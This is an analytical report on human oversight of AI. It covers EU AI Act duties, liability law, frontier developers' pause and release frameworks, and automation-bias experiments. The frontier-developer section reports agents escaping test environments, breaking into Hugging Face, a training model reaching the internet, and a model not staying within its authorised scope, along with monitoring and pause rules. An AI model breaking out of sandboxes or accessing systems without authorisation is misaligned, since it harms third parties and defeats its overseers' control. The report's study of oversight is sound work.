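The recruiter may never have had a real chance to help Ana. If 2,000 people apply and the software rejects 1,600, a recruiter with two eight-hour days to review the rejections has 36 seconds for each. If 80 of the rejections are wrong and the recruiter catches a quarter of them at that speed, 60 people are still wrongly rejected.

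More time may not be enough if the recruiter can't see why the software rejected someone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar objection, that people may judge AI decisions badly partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is hard to define effective oversight, or how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. If so, a regulator can easily check that the chain appointed an overseer but will find it much harder to check whether the oversight is effective.

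The Act combines Article 26's requirements for competence, training, authority and support with Article 14's design requirements. Design can help a lot. If the software marks the 160 rejections closest to its cut-off, the recruiter can spend six minutes on each. Suppose half of the 80 wrong rejections are in that group and the recruiter now catches four in five of them. That saves 32 applicants instead of 20 in the same two days. But the recruiter never looks at the other 1,440 rejections, so the marking would not have helped Ana if the software had given her a very low score. The provider's choice of which cases to mark therefore matters as much as the recruiter's judgment.

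A European standard should eventually turn these general duties into specific requirements. The German standards body, DIN, has published its edition of the draft, prEN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also lists limits on residual risk where the provider relies on the deployer's oversight measures, which could discourage providers from leaving a dangerous fault for the recruiter to catch. DIN says the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the final wording may differ. It also says the standard is aimed primarily at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help the software company more than the shop chain.

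Proving what the recruiter did is a separate problem, as it is for approvals in coding tools. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's community site, raises the question of whether an organisation could reconstruct six months later what a reviewer saw and whether the reviewer could have intervened. Deployers must normally keep logs for at least six months, so the records may no longer exist if an applicant complains in the seventh month.

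### What other law decides

Ana would probably rely on equality law. If she can show facts that suggest sex discrimination, EU rules require the employer to prove that there was none. She doesn't have to work out whether the software or the recruiter's review was at fault. But if the software had simply misread her diploma, she might have no claim, because private employers are generally free to make poor choices as long as they don't discriminate.

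She could also use data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually demand human review. The chain would reply that a recruiter reviewed the result, and a court might have to decide whether 36 seconds counted as a real review. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but that right doesn't include compensation.

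Member states may protect workers more strongly than the Act does, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. A country could, for example, give works councils more say over the software an employer uses.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm involving AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a deployer had failed to monitor a system or to suspend it when required, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the failure caused the harmful output. The proposal included no similar presumption against a deployer that suspended a system without good reason. It also wasn't meant to cover harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account, so it might not have helped Ana. In February 2025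 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it didn't expect an agreement.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court must presume that the product was defective if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the person suffered. A badly designed stop control could therefore lead to a compensation claim as well as action by a regulator.

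The directive can cover harm from stopping. If an AI-controlled infusion pump shuts down for no reason and the patient is injured, the patient can argue that the pump was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a nurse should have restarted the pump. This gives the nurse some protection from being used as a liability sink, although national law decides whether the manufacturer can recover part of the compensation from the hospital.

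But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial losses aren't enough, so neither Ana nor Marek can claim for a lost job. The directive also leaves national courts to decide whether a deployer was careless in choosing its overseer, or in suspending a system too late or too readily.

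### Postponed dates and missing guidance

The rules for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates for high-risk systems.

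| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive starts to cover new products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

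Older systems in private use may remain exempt from these duties for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to hiring software already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling the same model. A chain that bought such software in 2027 could still use it in 2032 without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26, although equality and data protection law would apply throughout.

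The Omnibus also moved AI in factory machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules, to which the Commission must add similar requirements by August 2028. It weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must support their employees' knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

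Companies preparing for these dates have little official guidance on oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. Guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will come later, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). In the meantime, companies can consult the *Human oversight guideline*, an explanation of Article 14 by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

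### Approval points in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that an organisation divide responsibility among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and use contracts to settle what outside developers and suppliers must do. The organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do.

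It also recommends deciding in advance where an agent must wait for human approval. Suitable points include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour, and actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. Requests for approval should be easy to understand, and the organisation should check regularly whether its reviewers are still exercising judgment.

If the shop chain's software were an agent that could email applicants, the Singapore framework would support a pause for approval before it sent a rejection. The EU Act requires that the chain's recruiter be able to override the agent, but outside biometric identification it has no general rule that the agent must wait for approval. The EU rule can be enforced with fines, while Singapore's recommendation is voluntary unless another law or a contract requires the same thing. An approval point would let the recruiter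 stop Ana's rejection before it was sent, but with 1,600 rejections waiting, the recruiter would still have only 36 seconds to review hers.

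## Frontier AI developers: who decides whether training or release continues

Much as the shop chain can suspend its hiring software whenever it likes, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, can decide for themselves when to stop training a model, when to resume and when to release it. The largest developers have published frameworks that divide these decisions among executives, advisers and directors. OpenAI had to make several such decisions in about ten weeks in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems.

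### Who recommends and who decides

Each framework sets thresholds of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. The table shows who does what when a model reaches a threshold. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it lists the decision-makers named in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more powers.

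| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders | Staff who draw up a response plan |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Internal councils |
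| Who can object | Employees can report breaches. The Trust can request an outside review of risk reports | Employees can raise concerns. The board can reverse the decision | The councils can withhold approval |
| Who is told | The board and the Trust | The board committee, employees who ask for a summary, and the public at major releases | Governments, if the company finds a serious unaddressed risk to public safety |

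OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest of the three about the final decision. The chief executive or a designated person decides whether to release a model and accepts any residual risk, which makes that person a responsibility anchor in Wang and Liu's sense. The leadership may act without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group can't delay the decision.

The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the rotation balances continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Advisers who want another term therefore depend on the leaders they advise.

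OpenAI's board of directors is a stronger check, since it can reverse the chief executive's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and OpenAI (2025) says the committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a condition that directors consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A director who votes to hold back a model therefore shouldn't have to weigh the investors' losses. But the mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone, so a director could still count delayed benefits as a reason to release the model.

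At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a permanent position, takes part in the decision, so the chief executive doesn't decide alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in daily work. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

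These new powers let the Trust find out about a problem, but they don't let it stop a training run. The Trust could eventually replace the directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that would take far too long if a model were already misbehaving. A commenter on the 2023 post about the Trust doubted that it would provide "a meaningful check" in practice.

Google DeepMind relies on councils to approve response plans. An outsider can learn which body approves a plan, but not which of its members would have to explain a bad one, so an investigator would face the problem of many hands: the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a decision that many people shared.

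Who decides matters because whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

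### What happened to the promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures. A clarification from April 2026 instead states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even where the policy doesn't require it. A manager who is worried about a model can use this freedom without first proving that the model has crossed a threshold. But because such a pause is optional, nobody can accuse Anthropic of breaking the policy if it doesn't pause.

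OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt can end. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

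Google DeepMind's framework was looser from the start. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready.

The OpenAI framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. This is close to the excuse Thompson rejects, that somebody else would have done it anyway. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, even though it is the one that wants to lower the safeguards.

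A developer can relax a rule that it has just broken. Anthropic itself disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its reason was plausible, since hurried tests can miss what a model can do, but no outside body could reject it.

### The warning in June and the break-in in July

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructs these dates from the companies' own accounts.

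OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious behaviour on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the break-in, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After a later outage, staff removed the compromised system and revoked credentials. Cyber evaluations then resumed before anyone had connected the warnings. Letting them resume was an execution decision, though the people involved may have seen it as an ordinary repair.

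It is hard to tell who should have made that decision under the Preparedness Framework. The framework mainly covers releases and important internal deployments, but this model was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI may apply the framework to a model still in training if it expects a severe risk, but the framework has no rule for what happens when a monitor raises an alarm during a test.

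### From the first pause to the October restart

The table lists what OpenAI decided after the break-in. Several of the decisions concern reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Astra is the model OpenAI released in September.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Rule | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pause model use in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | None cited | The break-in |
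| 7 August | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls | Preparedness Framework | Tests and expert opinion could not rule out Critical cyber ability |
| Announced 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks, and hold the largest planned run for longer | New internal standards that go beyond the framework | The break-in and the Astra results |
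| 28 August | Restart the large run | The new safety and security requirements | OpenAI's statement that they were in place |
| 1 September | Rate Astra as Critical and judge its safeguards good enough for release | Preparedness Framework | Tests of its abilities and behaviour |
| 20 September | Halt training and evaluation of the most capable models | None cited in the accounts used here | A model in training had reached the internet |
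| Reported 28 September | Shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 1 October | Resume training | Completion of repairs | Agents had tried to escape, and OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) explain the decisions from the first pause to 1 September. All three use "we" throughout, and none names the person who decided or mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

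Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the Critical rating to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but that doesn't show that she made the decision. Under the framework, either the chief executive or a designated person must have accepted the residual risk of releasing Astra, and it isn't clear from the posts which of them did.

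Who was doing the assessments is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The pause of 7 August shows how much the halting rule leaves to interpretation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. That complies with the rule if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard; otherwise, OpenAI should have halted all of Astra's development as soon as it treated the model as Critical.

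In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the existing definition of Critical to Astra and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

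### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI published more evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the large run. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to build a test in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

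A result of zero depends heavily on the number of tests, which the post doesn't give. If a model does something wrong in none of n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n

with 95% confidence. After 100 clean tests, the rate could therefore be 3%, and 1,000 agents with that rate would make about 30 attempts. With 10,000 clean tests, the same calculation gives at most 0.3 attempts. There is also a risk that the model behaves well in a test modelled on the last incident and badly in a situation nobody has thought of.

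For the restart on 28 August, OpenAI wrote only that the new requirements were in place. It had planned to check the models' behaviour first with smaller training runs, but it didn't report the results of those runs separately in its post of 1 September.

Another model in training reached the internet 23 days after the restart. The monitoring worked much better this time. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

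Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

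OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

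The public knows least about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but not for models it doesn't release. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out whether OpenAI was too cautious, and other developers may not learn what the tests revealed, even if the results justified shelving the model.

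### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI's August rules give people much closer to the work the authority to stop a run. When monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the teams must pause the run immediately if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams must therefore stop when in doubt, whereas Knight Capital's staff kept a faulty system running while they tried to understand it.

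OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the record of the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If the teams had used their full 30 minutes to respond, they would have paused the run about an hour after the escape. But OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied, so a new kind of failure might take longer to detect.

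The rule doesn't specify whose judgment prevails if the research team calls an alarm false and the security team disagrees, or who may restart the run. Both gaps would be worrying in a nuclear plant or on a drilling rig, because people under pressure would have to work out the chain of command themselves.

Stopping a model has become faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its own stop button.

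OpenAI reports significant delays to research from these measures and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Customers can also lose work, because Astra's monitors may stop a legitimate task. Someone using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

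Suppose a hospital's security team sets Astra to repair a flaw overnight through that interface. A false alarm stops the work at 2 a.m., and the flaw is still open when the team arrives in the morning. OpenAI plans to reduce such interruptions, and in its framework it asks the Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But the framework doesn't make anyone in particular accountable for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

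### What the law requires of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the most specific about roles inside a company. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, monitoring them and checking that the controls work. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing them. A different executive, who doesn't run the same activities, monitors the risks, and an internal or external auditor can check the controls. This separation should help when the head of research wants a training run to continue.

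Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the EU AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches those duties, up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), identifies which of its companies is accountable to each regulator. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, under the oversight of its directors, and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes decisions about a model.

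California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Its main effect is to make a company's own promises legally binding, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require a named officer, a board committee or an outside auditor.

OpenAI's rule to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company has designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. That document labels the same level of cyber ability Tier 3 but doesn't require a halt at that level. OpenAI could therefore argue that abandoning the rule wouldn't violate SB 53. A court might disagree, because the two documents refer to each other.

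SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face break-in may not fit either category. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, and its *Pacing our model development* calls for a duty to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

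New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it seems to have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and has linked this to its commitments under the accord.

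### Admission, testimony and liability

A developer can tell the public about an incident long before a court decides whether it broke the law. ITPro's list of the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure includes the hacking of an Australian government web portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

An admission of this kind can establish that a company's agents did something, which the first section calls causal responsibility. It does not establish whether anyone was careless or who could have prevented it. A company may also admit only what it has found. Raftari reports that Anthropic missed one incident from January 2026 in its first company-wide review and disclosed it only in September. Google told three organisations that its Gemini model had accessed their systems during a test in May, but it made no public announcement at first, reportedly because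 it judged that they had suffered no damage.

Testimony adds accountability because a named executive has to answer questions the company didn't choose. But that executive may not have made the decision, and the committee can't award compensation. In Australia, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 generally prevents a court from relying on parliamentary testimony to prove fault, so a claimant would have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

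Liability depends on the particular law. For example, unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime under Australia's Criminal Code only if someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A company can be treated as having that intention if its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. The prosecutor would normally also have to show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the act, and an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in this sense. A company could therefore admit that its AI system accessed the data without authorisation and still be acquitted.

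California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. He also alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which may make the facts easier to prove. The court still has to decide whether OpenAI's conduct broke the law.

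### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions with developers is that they can act quickly and know their own systems. In September an OpenAI employee was examining the alert within 18 minutes of the breach. A government official would have needed longer just to find out which of many training runs was involved. OpenAI also paused its work several times at considerable cost, including times when its framework did not clearly require it.

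Developers may also be more open if an admission doesn't automatically bring a government shutdown. Controllers' associations make a similar argument about aviation accidents.

The main argument against letting the developer decide is that it pays for a pause while other people suffer much of the harm from continuing. In the stopping threshold from the first section, OpenAI's share b of the stopping cost is large and its share a of the harm may be small, which would likely lead it to stop too rarely. Its pauses in August and September suggest that something else, perhaps fear of regulation or real concern about the models, also affected its decisions. But those pauses came after a public scandal, whereas the evaluation continued in June, when only OpenAI's staff knew about the warning.

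The developer also sets the thresholds, appoints the advisers and judges the evidence. Each role is defensible because outsiders know less about the models. Together, these roles allow a chief executive to release a model unless the board objects.

The need for speed is a good reason to let a developer stop its own system. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer decide alone on restarts and releases, which can usually wait for a second opinion. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for weeks before 28 August, and an outside evaluator could have spent some of that time checking the new controls. METR and Redwood could likewise have checked the repairs before training resumed on 1 October.

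An outside approver might be too cautious, however. If METR had to sign off on every restart, people would blame it for the next break-in but rarely for a month of unnecessary delay. Delay also harms people, such as those at a hospital waiting for a better tool to find its security flaws. The approver would need to explain refusals as well as approvals, preferably by a deadline.

OpenAI's new agreements provide some of what such a check would need. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. As ITPro describes them, the agreements give these organisations access to evidence and provide for public reports, but don't give the organisations authority to keep a run paused.

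## Whether naming a responsible person changes what people do

OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, answer for releasing a model, and a plant's bypass form might have a line for the shift manager's signature. Both arrangements rely on people deciding more carefully when they know they will have to explain the decision. Psychologists have tested this since at least the early 1980s, but few of their experiments involved people working with automated aids. Separate experiments study whom others blame afterwards, but neither kind of evidence can settle whether the blame is fair.

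### Students in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite better evidence. An operator could leave the solvent pump running at dangerous pressure because no alarm sounded (omission), or stop a pump that is working properly because of a false alarm (commission).

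In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people make both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to track a target on a screen while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

The aid failed to report six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none.

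Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing the aid to eliminate automation bias would have led to more mistakes overall.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. One group of students was not accountable for its performance. The other groups expected to have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their tracking. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not show the same improvement.

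So it matters what the named person has to explain. A control-room operator who must justify every minute of lost production is, in effect, accountable more for speed than for accuracy. The experiment is not evidence that such an operator would check an alarm more carefully.

Naming a second person doesn't necessarily help either. In a companion experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches might work better, since each person must confirm the match separately.

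The results are weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference, possibly because pilots already expect to answer for everything they do in a cockpit. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable.

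Later experiments were small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but holding students accountable removed that difference. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently but didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive, and those expecting an interview may have changed their behaviour simply because they knew somebody was keeping a record.

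Having something at stake may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks suited to their jobs. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The experts had more reason to check the advice, but they also knew more, so the comparison can't show whether motive or skill explains the difference.

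The effect of naming a responsible person seems to depend largely on who will question them. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research on accountability and found that it improves thinking most when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, but don't know what their audience wants to hear. Wilkins points out that people at work usually do know what their audience wants to hear. An operator whose manager hates stoppages may therefore prepare good reasons for not stopping instead of thinking harder about whether to stop. *Do the Right Thing* also describes an experiment in which accountability raised people's confidence in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

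### Approving what an agent does

No experiment seems to have compared accountable and unaccountable people approving an AI agent's actions yet. The studies from 2026 mostly compare ways of asking for approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

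The standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and about 15 points less than the model's review. The 35 people in this group each set four rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them after a person had approved them.

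A log could therefore identify an approver for nine out of ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead. The result shows that having an identifiable approver isn't enough to prevent such actions, but not that accountability fails, because Yan didn't vary whether people would have to defend their approvals. Some participants may also have liked the extra actions, or approved them because no real money or messages were involved.

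Real users sometimes stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

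One way to make people think is to ask for their own decision before showing them the machine's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found this reduces overreliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't do it. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer satisfaction will therefore probably choose one that makes overreliance more likely.

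### How much the operator adds

Some approvers have almost nothing to decide. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one. For some participants, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

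People given a single option made better choices because the system had left them the right one in every situation except the last, where every action led to a crash. They also felt less responsible for a crash than other participants. Two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, but did not lead to significantly better choices than six. Participants could also reject every option, but did so in under 2% of decisions, which is understandable because it did nothing to save a drone in the air.

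Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure what a person adds to the machine's decision. In its simplest form, for a system that gives a signal and an operator who then acts, the measure is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's signal. H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures in bits how uncertain the operator's action is to someone who hasn't seen the signal:

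H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of action x, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible actions. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

In this formula, p(y) is the probability of signal y, and p(x|y) is the probability that the operator takes action x after seeing it. The first sum runs over the signals and the second over the actions. The score ranges from 0, when the signal completely determines what the operator does, to 1, when the signal makes no difference.

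Suppose the pump's controller recommends stopping half the time and running the other half, and the operator follows it 90% of the time in either case. The operator then stops the pump half the time overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

and the score is 0.47. An operator who always obeys scores 0. An operator who ignores the controller and tosses a coin scores 1, so a high score is no sign of good judgment.

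### The milk tank

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's 30 milk tanks has a sensor that alerts the control room when the tank is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts that alert, the detergent ruins the milk.

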